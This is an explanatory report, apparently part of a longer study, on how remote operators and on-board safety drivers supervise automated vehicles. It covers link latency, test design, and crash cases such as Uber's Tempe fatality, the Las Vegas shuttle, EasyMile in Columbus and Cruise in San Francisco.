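The average one-way delays that companies reported to the senator's office ranged from 100 ms to at least 300 ms. The highest worst-case figure was 500 ms, from the shuttle company May Mobility. Such delays may be acceptable for remote assistance because the vehicle continues to drive itself. Tesla, which also allows its staff to drive remotely, provided neither an average nor a worst-case figure.

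### When the link drops during an override

Suppose the operator has taken over and is steering the shuttle behind the cyclist when the connection fails. The shuttle has left its planned path, and the last command it received was to turn. It cannot simply return control to the software, which was wrong about the cyclist a moment ago.

The shuttle first has to detect that the link has failed. If it waits half a second for the next command while heading 10 degrees off course at 30 km/h, it moves about 70 centimetres sideways, enough to leave a lane with 40 centimetres of free space. A limit of 0.1 seconds reduces this to 14 centimetres, but a brief disturbance could then trigger an unnecessary stop.

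A partial failure is harder to detect. The video can be several seconds late while commands still arrive almost immediately. A vehicle that checks only whether commands are arriving would treat the connection as working and carry out commands based on outdated video. To prevent this, engineers can have each command include the time when the camera captured the image on the operator's screen. The vehicle can then reject commands based on images that are too old.

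Once the shuttle detects the failure, it must stop without further instructions. This is fairly simple if the operator was only braking, because the shuttle can keep braking until it stops. If the operator was steering, the shuttle needs a short stopping path that it has continually updated during the override, and preferably a separate sensor system to check that the path is clear. When the connection returns, the shuttle should discard any old commands and remain stationary until the operator confirms they can see the current scene.

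The companies' letters describe easier cases. An Aurora truck that receives no response from its remote staff carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Waymo's vehicles can continue to a suitable stopping place if they lose contact. Both responses depend on a reliable automated driving system that was in control throughout.

Tesla avoids much of the problem by limiting the speeds at which its operators may drive. According to Tesla's letter, they can take direct control only at 2 mph (3 km/h) or less and may not exceed 10 mph (16 km/h). The system also checks the connection quality before it accepts commands. From 16 km/h, a vehicle braking hard needs only about 2 metres to stop. But such a system cannot save the cyclist either, because the operator cannot take control of a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h.

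### What better displays, second networks and lower speeds achieve

A predictive display calculates where the vehicle will be when the operator's next command reaches it and draws that position on the delayed picture. This helps with steering through a gap, because the operator can see the likely result of a movement before the camera shows it. The display cannot show a cyclist who rode into view after the camera took the picture.

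A second mobile network helps when the first briefly performs poorly. In an example from Fezeu and colleagues, the car switched between T-Mobile and Verizon, using whichever had more capacity. The total delay per picture stayed below 100 ms except when capacity dropped so suddenly that the system's estimate was wrong. Splitting each picture between the networks is less reliable, because the slower one delays the whole picture. Sending a complete copy over both avoids this but doubles the data, and neither method helps if both networks fail at the same time.

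Reducing speed leaves more time for every kind of delay, including a slow human reaction, and it gains far more time than any improvement to the camera or screen. Halving the shuttle's speed from 30 to 15 km/h increases the margin for the cyclist from 1.2 seconds to almost 4.6. The shuttle could then stop in time even if the image of her arrived 4 seconds late, as it might have in the worst moments in Minneapolis.

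### Crashes while a remote person was driving

Tesla's crash reports from 2025 and 2026 to NHTSA, the US road safety authority, describe five collisions of its robotaxis under remote control. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the descriptions of the first two. *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (Electrek, 2026) covers the third, and *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (UA.News) covers the two most recent.

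| Date and place | What the vehicle hit | Speed | Distance covered in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a kerb | 8 mph (13 km/h) | 1.8 m |
| January 2026, Austin | A barricade at a construction site | 9 mph (14 km/h) | 2.0 m |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph (3 km/h) | 0.4 m |
| August 2026, Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph (0.6 km/h) | 0.1 m |
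| August 2026, Austin | A dumpster in an alley | 1 mph (1.6 km/h) | 0.2 m |

The published accounts mention damage but no injuries. They do not give the latency, so the last column uses the half-second from Luxembourg as an illustration. In Dallas, the vehicle would have moved only about 10 centimetres during that delay. The operator more likely misjudged the gap between a concrete mixer and the SUV, or could not see it properly. The hidden tree stump also suggests a problem with the view. Latency could have played a larger part in the first two crashes, at 8 and 9 mph.

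In those two cases, a safety monitor was in the vehicle and the collision still happened. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel. In its descriptions, Tesla says only that a monitor was present, not whether the monitor tried to intervene. The crashes still support the concern that a person on board cannot always correct a remote driver's mistake, even below 15 km/h.

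Tesla does not publish the number of remote interventions, so how often remote driving ends in a crash is unknown. Every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as Electrek notes, because the database records only crashes. Five crashes would be alarming if there had been 100 interventions, but not if there had been 100,000 and the crashes were minor.

A comparison with other companies does not help much either. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article by a critic of Tesla, counted more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021. It found none that described a remote person driving, which is unsurprising because both companies say that their staff do not drive remotely.

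Other cases may have gone unrecognised. According to Motorhead, in two of the five reports Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the relevant data field, and the operator's role appears only in the written description. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified.

In at least four of the five cases, the vehicle had stopped or could not continue when the operator took over. The reports are therefore evidence about freeing stuck vehicles, not about emergency overrides at normal speed.

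### How to test a particular route

To find out whether a remote operator is fast enough for a given route, a developer has to measure the time from when a hazard becomes visible at the vehicle until the vehicle starts to brake on the operator's command. This includes the video delay, the operator's reaction time and the brakes' response time. The developer can then compare the total with the time available at each point on the route, which depends on the vehicle's speed and how far ahead a cyclist could first appear.

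Testing whether a remote operator can see and act in time requires a safety driver on board and an operator who does not know when a hazard will appear. Engineers can insert an image of a cyclist into the camera feed before the vehicle compresses it, then record the operator's brake command without applying the brakes. They can time the brakes separately on a closed track. GPS-synchronised clocks like those used in Luxembourg would make the times comparable, but the sensors would have to work without the cables that kept the Luxembourg car stationary.

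The test conditions should be as unfavourable as those the operator will face later, so the tests should include rush hour, every junction and the end of a long, uneventful shift. They should also use the planned number of vehicles, because the median delay more than doubled when Fezeu and colleagues simulated two vehicles sending large amounts of sensor data at once.

An average response time does not show how often the operator would be too late. To show with 95% confidence that this happens in fewer than one case in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure. That many surprise events would also keep the operator unusually alert. It is more practical to record the technical delay continuously over hundreds of laps, test human reactions less often and combine the two distributions. This works only if the trials also include periods of poor video, when people may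 react more slowly.

Safety drivers also miss things, so they should face equivalent surprises on a closed track with the same sightlines. If the remote operator intervenes too late more often than the safety drivers do at a particular junction, the developer can lower the speed there and repeat the test, or keep someone on board for that part of the route.

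## How well do people in the vehicle intervene?

A safety driver can see a cyclist without a data link, but only if she is watching the road. The German test rule requires a person at the vehicle and assumes that this person will notice and correct errors. In American tests, people on board have looked at a phone instead of the road, left the controls in storage, and steered away from one vehicle into the path of another.

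### The fatal crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 running Uber's experimental software, had been driving itself at 45 mph (72 km/h) with a safety driver behind the wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and cameras. The table is based on NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

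| Time to impact | Software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Radar detects the pedestrian, software classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object, predicted path never crosses the car's | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | New classification: bicycle, again not in the car's path | Still looking down |
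| 1.5 s | Unknown object partly in the lane, software plans to pass it on the right | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle fully in the car's path, passing no longer possible, one-second braking delay begins | Still looking down |
| about 1 s | Braking delay continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Alert sounds, software plans a gradual slowdown | Eyes on the road |
| 0.02 s | Automated driving ends | Turns the wheel |
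| 0 s | Impact at 39 mph (63 km/h) | |
| 0.7 s after | | Brakes |

The software tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. As in the cyclist example, the software detected a person but predicted their movement wrongly.

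Uber deliberately built in the one-second braking delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. During that second, the software held back hard braking while it checked the hazard and gave the safety driver a chance to take over, but it did not alert her when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, braking at the software's limit could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not programmed the car to brake hard only to lessen an impact.

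The camera facing the safety driver showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the three minutes before the crash she looked there 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its log contained no input from her at that time.

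NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 74 metres from the point of collision. NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it in time. The 1.9-second figure looks cautious. Police measured a possible deceleration of 9 metres per second squared there. At that rate, the car needed about 22 metres to stop, which leaves 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, for noticing and reacting.

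The safety driver's presence did not help the pedestrian, but she had a better view from her seat than a screen might have given her. In the recordings from two forward-facing cameras, the pedestrian becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. Anyone relying on them would have had 0.9 seconds to react, too little to stop the car even with no delay on the remote link. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much further than the recordings suggested. A developer could install better cameras for remote driving but would have to test them on dark streets.

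### Why nobody at Uber noticed

NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. Uber prohibited phone use and had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company identified 18 safety drivers who had broken the phone rule, dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine.

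NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode and received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. She spent a third of her driving time looking down, so even a few minutes of randomly chosen video would probably have revealed the problem.

She was also alone in the car. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver so that it could run more cars. A new tablet made the recording easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to use it.

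Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency brake during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The emergency brake alone avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real brake might have done somewhat worse. Even so, keeping it active would have given the pedestrian some protection that did not depend on the safety driver's attention.

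The investigators saw the distraction as typical of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it usually works. Research across several industries shows that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. By the time of the crash, Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Better software therefore makes a safety driver less useful, because there are fewer errors to catch and the driver becomes less likely to catch them.

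### Las Vegas: a controller in storage

Even an attentive person needs a usable control to intervene. On 8 November 2017, a Navya shuttle in Las Vegas was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day of public service. It had no steering wheel or pedals. The attendant had emergency stop buttons on the wall and a hand-held controller for manual driving, but the controller was in an enclosed storage space at one end of the cabin.

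According to NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, an autonomous shuttle detected a lorry reversing towards an alley from 45 metres away and began to slow down at 30 metres. The attendant pressed a stop button when the shuttle was 3.1 metres from the lorry and had almost stopped by itself. He and the passengers waved, and he struck the window with his palm, but the lorry kept moving. Its front tyre hit the shuttle eleven seconds after the shuttle had stopped. The damage was minor, and no one was hurt.

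The stop button added almost nothing to what the shuttle was already doing. With the controller in hand, the attendant could have sounded the horn or, if the road behind was clear, reversed. Reversing at 1 metre per second for five of those 11 seconds would have moved the shuttle back 5 metres. The attendant told investigators that he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was the policy of Keolis, the operating company.

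NTSB attributed the collision mainly to the lorry driver, who had expected the shuttle to stop far enough away. It said a contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control in an emergency. Yet Keolis had told the road safety authority NHTSA, in its application to import the shuttle, that trained staff would be where they could take control if needed.

The shuttle could arguably also have met the wording of the German test rule, which does not specify how quickly the on-site override must be available. The KBA could close this gap through a permit condition that the attendant must be able to take over within, say, one second and without leaving their place.

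Navya could also have driven the shuttle from its control centre in Lyon, but did not because the network delay would have made remote driving unsafe. The shuttle had an on-site override for the attendant, but it was in a storage space when he needed it.

### An override that caused a collision

Even a quick override can lead to a collision. On 19 October 2018, a Waymo test van was driving itself at 21 mph (34 km/h) in the middle lane of a road in Mountain View, California. A car on its left began to move into the van's lane to get around a lorry. The test driver took over and steered right, where a motorcyclist travelling at 28 mph (45 km/h) had just pulled out to overtake. The motorcycle and the van's rear corner collided, and the motorcyclist went to hospital, according to Waymo's account in the California DMV's *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018).

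The motorcycle was gaining on the van by about 3 metres per second, so even a driver who had recently checked the mirror might have missed it. Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) that the software had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted their movements. In Waymo's simulation, the van slowed, moved slightly within its own lane and avoided a collision.

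Waymo has an obvious interest in this result, and the article does not describe what the simulation assumed about the other car. The motorcyclist would most likely have passed the van safely if the van had stayed in its lane, and that conclusion hardly needs a simulation. But the conclusion that the van would also have avoided the car on its left depends on Waymo's model.

In a similar case before the Tempe crash, an Uber operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle, steered away and hit a parked car. In both cases the person reacted to a real hazard and steered into something else. Braking in lane would have avoided those two collisions, although it has risks too, such as being hit from behind. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the back of the test car.

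This also affects how to count overrides, because a log that records only whether and how fast the safety driver intervened would list the Mountain View takeover as a success.

### How long attention lasts

Research on sustained attention began in the 1940s with radar operators, who had to watch a screen for rare signals. *Underload on the Road*, an article on partially automated driving, reports that in studies since then, performance has declined mainly in the first 15 minutes and levelled off over the next 30 to 90. The decline is more likely when the task demands little and the signals are rare, as when someone supervises a vehicle that usually drives well. Someone in a control room can expect the same difficulty, since the early subjects were also sitting at screens.

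*Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* measured attention directly using event-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to individual stimuli. Attention decreased early in automated driving, apparently because the task seemed undemanding. It also declined after prolonged driving, whether or not the car was automated. The participants were supervising partial automation, not testing experimental software, and trained safety drivers may stay attentive for longer.

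*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* explains that people whose attention is fading also tend to look for something else to do. That may contribute to phone use among safety drivers, but it does not explain why the streaming in Tempe began, because the phone started playing the show at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road.

### How quickly people take over

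Average takeover times vary widely between experiments. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* gives study averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. It also cites an analysis by Favarò and colleagues (2019) of 1,143 takeovers in vehicles from four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, close to the one second assumed for the safety driver in the cyclist example.

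At 30 km/h, a safety driver who reacts in 1.14 seconds stops the shuttle about 8 metres before the cyclist's path. One who takes 2.72 seconds starts braking 2 metres before the path and reaches it at 24 km/h. Both average reaction times may be too short for this case, because the safety driver gets no request to take over and must first notice the error herself.

There is also evidence that safety drivers intervene when they have a reason to stay alert. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) covers training drives in Las Vegas in which people learned to drive a car remotely while a safety driver sat in it. The researchers analysed 183 cases from 14,292 km of driving, or one every 78 km, in which the safety driver overrode a trainee who had reacted wrongly or not at all.

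Such frequent errors probably help keep a safety driver attentive, but good automation may make far fewer. The 183 cases also include only errors that the safety driver corrected, so they cannot show how many the driver missed or how many would have led to a crash.

### Robotaxi tests in 2025 and 2026

When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, the monitor usually sat in the front passenger seat and could stop the car from there but not steer it. This is on-site deactivation without an override, much like the Las Vegas attendant's stop button. This arrangement would not satisfy the German test rule or the British Code for public roads, and California requires the test driver to sit in the driver's seat.

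A monitor with a stop button can protect a cyclist if the monitor reacts promptly and the car brakes hard. They have less control over a car that is steering towards a kerb or an oncoming lorry, because they can only reduce the speed of the impact. A stop button is better suited to slow errors. In August 2026, a passenger in Austin filmed a Tesla robotaxi with nobody at the wheel creeping forward, backing up and then driving through a row of plastic posts, as TechRadar's *Tesla Robotaxi crashes into bollards as Cybercab public testing looms* reported. A monitor in either front seat would probably have had time to stop it.

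Crash rates are a poor measure of how well the monitors performed. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during the Austin rollout, whereas an insurance industry institute found that Waymo's had roughly 65% fewer in 2025. Waymo's cars mostly run without a monitor on board, so the quality of the software may matter more than having a monitor. But the companies operate in different places, and minor robotaxi collisions are more likely to be counted than minor collisions between human drivers. A record of each time a monitor stopped a car, and why, would be more useful for judging the monitors.

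In a lawsuit over Tesla's tests in Houston, a former manager of safety drivers behind the wheel alleges that he had to oversee 38 vehicles running in three shifts, although Tesla's own limit was 15 operators per manager, according to SlashGear's *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*. Supervision was supposed to include audits of video clips and weekly ride-alongs, according to *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'* (Campbell, 2026). If each car had a different driver on every shift, weekly one-hour rides with each driver would take 114 hours a week.

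The suit also alleges that Tesla trained its operators to intervene only at the last possible moment so that it could gather data. These are allegations, and the first pre-trial conference was not due until November 2026. But developers do have an incentive to delay overrides, because an early override gives them less information. In the case of the cyclist, if a safety driver uses her spare 1.2 seconds to see whether the software will correct itself, any further hesitation will result in a collision.

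Being on board is also dangerous for the safety drivers. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* describes workplace safety data, obtained by TechCrunch, on at least 24 injuries to test drivers at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Most of the reported problems came from sudden braking or swerving. One driver caught a hand in a rapidly turning steering wheel, and another missed 175 days of work after a hard stop. Uber had told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel so they could take over quickly. This makes sense for the safety of other road users, but it puts the operators' hands close to a wheel that can move without warning. The figures do not include hours driven, so they cannot show whether this work is more dangerous than other driving jobs.

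### What could make safety drivers more reliable

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and stopped requiring the driver to record events. The NTSB considered the second person useful for spotting hazards and reminding the driver of their responsibilities. The Tempe driver was streaming a television show, which few people would do next to a colleague who is supposed to be watching the road, so the reminder might have been enough to prevent the crash.

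NTSB did not compare error rates for crews of one and two, so the size of the benefit from adding a second person is unknown. If each person independently missed one hazard in 20, both would miss one in 400. In practice the gain is smaller, because the passenger also has recording to do and two people on the same quiet street may lose concentration together. The passenger must also warn the driver in time, unless they have their own brake.

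Uber also reduced the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4 per shift and required a break after 2. This should reduce tiredness but does little about the decline in attention, which occurs mostly within 15 minutes. The Tempe driver was about two and a half hours into her shift and had spent only about 45 minutes of it driving, and NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. A two-person crew could swap seats every 15 or 20 minutes, which would fit the research on attention better than a break every two hours. Someone would still have to test whether swapping restores attention or only interrupts it.

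Attention monitoring is more clearly connected to what went wrong. Uber's new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If it had been set to 3 seconds in Tempe, the chime would have sounded 3 seconds before impact, leaving the driver at most about 2 seconds to look up, understand the scene and brake. More importantly, her glances away in the preceding minutes would have triggered several reports, and a supervisor could have ended the drive.

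Brain measurements can reveal when a driver is watching the road but thinking about something else, which a camera cannot detect. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* explores using spoken and visual messages to keep drivers engaged. Such messages might help on quiet stretches of road but could distract drivers at busy junctions.

Training seems to improve how people respond more than how well they watch. In virtual-reality experiments with 104 people and 304 takeover attempts, Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, found that previous experience of taking over reduced the risk of an unsafe, slow takeover. People who did other tasks during automated driving reacted more slowly to takeover requests. The Tempe driver had completed a three-week training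 programme that included practice on a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies, but this could not help her while she was looking down.

Making the controls easy to reach is probably the cheapest way to help attendants intervene. After the Las Vegas collision, Keolis told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout. The controller also applied the emergency brake when its control button was released. There are no before-and-after figures for the new policy, but inspectors can check compliance in seconds, which they cannot do for an attendant's concentration.

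### Data for a fair comparison with remote supervisors

A regulator comparing people on board with people in a control room needs to know how many hazards each group faced and how many it handled. Missed hazards seldom appear in logs, because most pass without a collision. Independent reviewers would have to find them in recordings, preferably without knowing who was supervising. They should also mark unnecessary and harmful overrides, and use simulations that the developer does not control to estimate what the software would have done without the override.

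For a fair comparison, safety drivers and remote supervisors need the same software version, routes, speeds, weather and shift lengths. Assigning shifts at random would prevent a developer from giving remote supervisors the easy routes. The records must also include crew size, breaks and attention monitoring, because it would be unfair to compare a lone safety driver at the end of a long shift with a remote supervisor whose camera sounds an alarm whenever they look away for too long.

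Measuring how reliably people intervene takes more hazards than a single shuttle can be expected to encounter, though a large fleet could manage it. To distinguish reliably between a group that catches 95% of hazards and one that catches 90%, researchers need roughly 430 hazards per group. If hazards occurred once every 78 km, as trainees' overrides did in Las Vegas, each group would have to cover about 34,000 km. With good software, hazards could be much rarer and the distance many times greater, so researchers would have to get part of the evidence from staged hazards on a closed track.

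The route test that only records the remote operator's brake commands could also be used for this comparison, because a safety driver watches the same drive. Reviewers could see who noticed each hazard first, at least until the safety driver braked and the remote operator could see this on the screen. The test should be possible even under the German test rule, because the remote operator could not override anything.

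## Is stopping the vehicle enough?

A person who notices the software's mistake in time, whether in the vehicle or at a screen, still needs a control that makes the situation safer. A stop button does not always do this, which is why it matters whether anyone can steer. Stopping ends most of the danger to people in front of the vehicle, but it can throw passengers to the floor or leave the vehicle in the way of a fire engine. The vehicle may also start moving again. In San Francisco in October 2023, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then drove on with her underneath it.

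### Three kinds of stop

A stop command can trigger very different manoeuvres, and some of them rely on much of the software that may have caused the problem.

| Kind of stop | What must still work | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate brake | Brakes and the connection from the button to them | Falling passengers, a collision from behind, a dangerous stopping place |
| Planned stop in lane | Also steering, and detection of the lane and of obstacles ahead | A blocked lane |
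| Stop at a suitable place | Also the map, positioning, path planning, and prediction of what other road users will do | Further driving with faulty software |

Engineers can wire an immediate brake so that it bypasses the automated driving software, a great advantage in a prototype. It works best when the stop is short, because a longer, gentler stop needs working steering. Suppose the shuttle is in a bend with a radius of 40 metres at 30 km/h when the steering fails and the wheels straighten. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it drifts about 30 centimetres off its line before it stops, just within the 40 centimetres of free space in its lane. If it brakes at 2.4 metres per second squared, it drifts 2.5 metres, probably into oncoming traffic.

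Stopping at a suitable place is the most demanding kind of stop for the vehicle. The AFGBV limits the risk by requiring an emergency driving function. If a defect forces an approved vehicle into a minimal risk condition, the vehicle must slow down and cover the remaining distance at walking pace with its hazard lights on. The low speed makes a collision less harmful, but covering 100 metres takes more than a minute, and the vehicle must still recognise road users such as cyclists during that time.

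The German test rule requires that someone be able to deactivate the vehicle, but it doesn't specify how the vehicle must then stop. A test permit should specify what the deactivation button does, because a person who presses it may expect the vehicle to brake immediately when it will instead look for a parking space.

### Braking with people standing up

At the German limit of 2.4 metres per second squared for standing or unbelted passengers, a shuttle needs far more room to stop than in hard braking:

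braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

From 30 km/h, the shuttle needs 14.5 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2.4 m/s², and 5 metres if it brakes hard, at 7 m/s². If the person at the button takes one second to react to the cyclist, the shuttle is still nearly 17 metres from her path, and even gentle braking stops it with about 2 metres to spare. If they take two seconds, only 8.3 metres remain. Hard braking still stops the shuttle with more than 3 metres to spare, but under gentle braking it reaches her path at about 20 km/h.

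A passenger standing in the aisle may need half a second to grab a pole. In that time, hard braking slows the shuttle by almost 13 km/h and gentle braking by about 4 km/h.

The limit applies to regular operation, so the law does not require the shuttle to keep to it when that would mean hitting the cyclist. The AFGBV allows vehicles to exceed the limit depending on the danger to passengers and others, and requires them to avoid collisions by emergency braking where possible. If a vehicle cannot protect the lives of both its passengers and people outside, it must not put the passengers first.

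A simple stop button gives the vehicle no information about why somebody pressed it, which could be a cyclist 8 metres ahead or a strange noise from the motor. Engineers could fit two buttons, one for a gentle stop and one for an emergency stop, but a frightened attendant might press the wrong one.

Lower speeds or seat belts would do more to shorten stopping distances. A gentle stop from 18 km/h takes 5.2 metres, only slightly more than a hard stop from 30 km/h. If everyone on board wears a seat belt, engineers can allow hard braking for every emergency stop.

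### A fall at 11 km/h in Columbus

On 20 February 2020, a self-driving shuttle made by EasyMile pulled away from a stop in Columbus, Ohio, and braked suddenly at 7.1 mph (11 km/h). One of the two passengers, a 44-year-old woman, fell from her seat and went to hospital with minor injuries.

Apparently nothing was in the way. *Developing a Safety Plan for Self-Driving Shuttles* (2024), by the city's transport programme, Smart Columbus, reports that EasyMile found the steering had deviated slightly from its permitted range. The shuttle was programmed to stop whenever that happened. The report also lists insects and another vehicle's exhaust among the possible triggers for such stops.

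According to Smart Cities Dive (2020), EasyMile called the stop "the safest response" and compared it to braking in trams and underground trains. This argument is only partly convincing. A steering fault is a good reason to stop, but a shuttle travelling at 11 km/h can stop in about 2 metres by braking at 2.4 metres per second squared. With a clear road ahead, braking harder had little benefit.

The safety operator on board could not soften the stop. Duncan (2020), in *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers*, described video from the shuttle in which the braking throws the operator off his feet in mid-sentence. An operator who stands while supervising may therefore be unable to use the on-site override just when the vehicle does something unexpected. A seat and a belt would help the operator stay able to use it.

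The operator then restarted the shuttle to get it out of the road, although the passenger who had fallen protested. Smart Columbus later told its operators to avoid moving a vehicle after an incident unless a supervisor or the police instructed them to, and then only in manual mode.

Five days after the fall, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states (Insurance Journal, 2020). The conditions for resuming included seat belts, spoken warnings about sudden stops, more operator training and an alternative manual remote control for the operator. EasyMile also adjusted the rules that triggered stops. Smart Columbus expected this to make sudden braking rarer but not to eliminate it. Loosening the rules further would add a risk, since a shuttle that tolerates larger steering errors may leave its lane before it stops.

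### The robotaxi that moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian at a junction in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi was in driverless service, with nobody on board and no remote supervisor watching it continuously.

The most detailed account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact, for less than a tenth of a second. It then set off to pull over, dragged her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) and came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact.

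Exponent traced the second movement to an error in the software's collision detection. Just before the impact, the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from its laser sensors, and the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. It therefore selected a stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop it would have selected for a frontal collision. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the position.

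The car finally stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault. The software never recognised that a woman was underneath, although a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis based on the commissioned report, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres) if the software had not registered the wheel fault.

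Cruise acknowledged in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) to NHTSA that the car should have stayed where it was, and would have done so with a software update. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, the 50,000 driverless test miles that California requires would have had only a 0.5% chance of producing such a collision. Road tests of that length are very unlikely to reveal such a fault, so engineers have to look for it by staging collisions with dummies, including dummies lying on the ground.

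### What a button or a brake pedal could have changed

According to Koopman, remote staff were connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, when it was already dragging the pedestrian. Even if one of them had understood the slightly delayed picture and pressed a stop button a second later, the car would already have been slowing down because of the wheel fault, so remote deactivation could have shortened the dragging only a little.

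What the button did would also have mattered. German-style deactivation sends a vehicle to the safest possible place. In San Francisco, the software was already trying to reach a place it considered safe, so that command might not have changed the manoeuvre. Only a command to brake and stay put would have helped.

A safety driver would have had a much better chance of preventing the dragging. She would have felt the impact and had 1.8 seconds before the car moved again, quite possibly with her foot already on the brake. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman thinks someone in the car could have prevented the dragging.

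She probably could not also have prevented the first impact. The pedestrian entered the robotaxi's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before the collision, and a safety driver needs a second to react. Exponent thought that a human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. Koopman argues that an attentive person might have slowed down earlier, on seeing a pedestrian stranded in the next lane. That is plausible for a cautious driver but hard to prove afterwards.

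The software could probably have avoided the collision. Koopman cites Exponent's calculations that braking immediately when the woman entered the lane would have prevented contact. The distances are consistent with this, since the car needed to decelerate at about 5 metres per second squared if it braked at once, or 7 if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. A vehicle limited to gentle braking to protect standing passengers would still have hit her.

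Koopman's main remedy for the second movement is to make a vehicle wait after a collision until remote staff allow it to move. This uses a remote person much better than an emergency stop button does. The vehicle stays still by default, so a slow connection delays it but injures nobody, and the person decides only whether it may move. In San Francisco, waiting would have taken seconds, plus the time somebody needed to check the cameras. The vehicle must still detect the collision, but it doesn't need to identify which side the impact came from.

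In its summary of the recall, NHTSA (2023) warned that further movement after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash.

### When the stopped vehicle is the hazard

A stationary vehicle is not always safe. The NTSB found that the Las Vegas shuttle had been stationary for eleven seconds when a lorry reversed into it.

According to Koopman, robotaxis had also repeatedly obstructed San Francisco's emergency services before the pedestrian crash. Koopman suspects that public criticism of stranded cars encouraged Cruise to make its vehicles pull over quickly. If so, the attempt to avoid stranded cars contributed to the vehicle pulling over after it hit the pedestrian. Koopman describes the obstructions without counting them, and the account does not show how much they delayed fire engines or ambulances.

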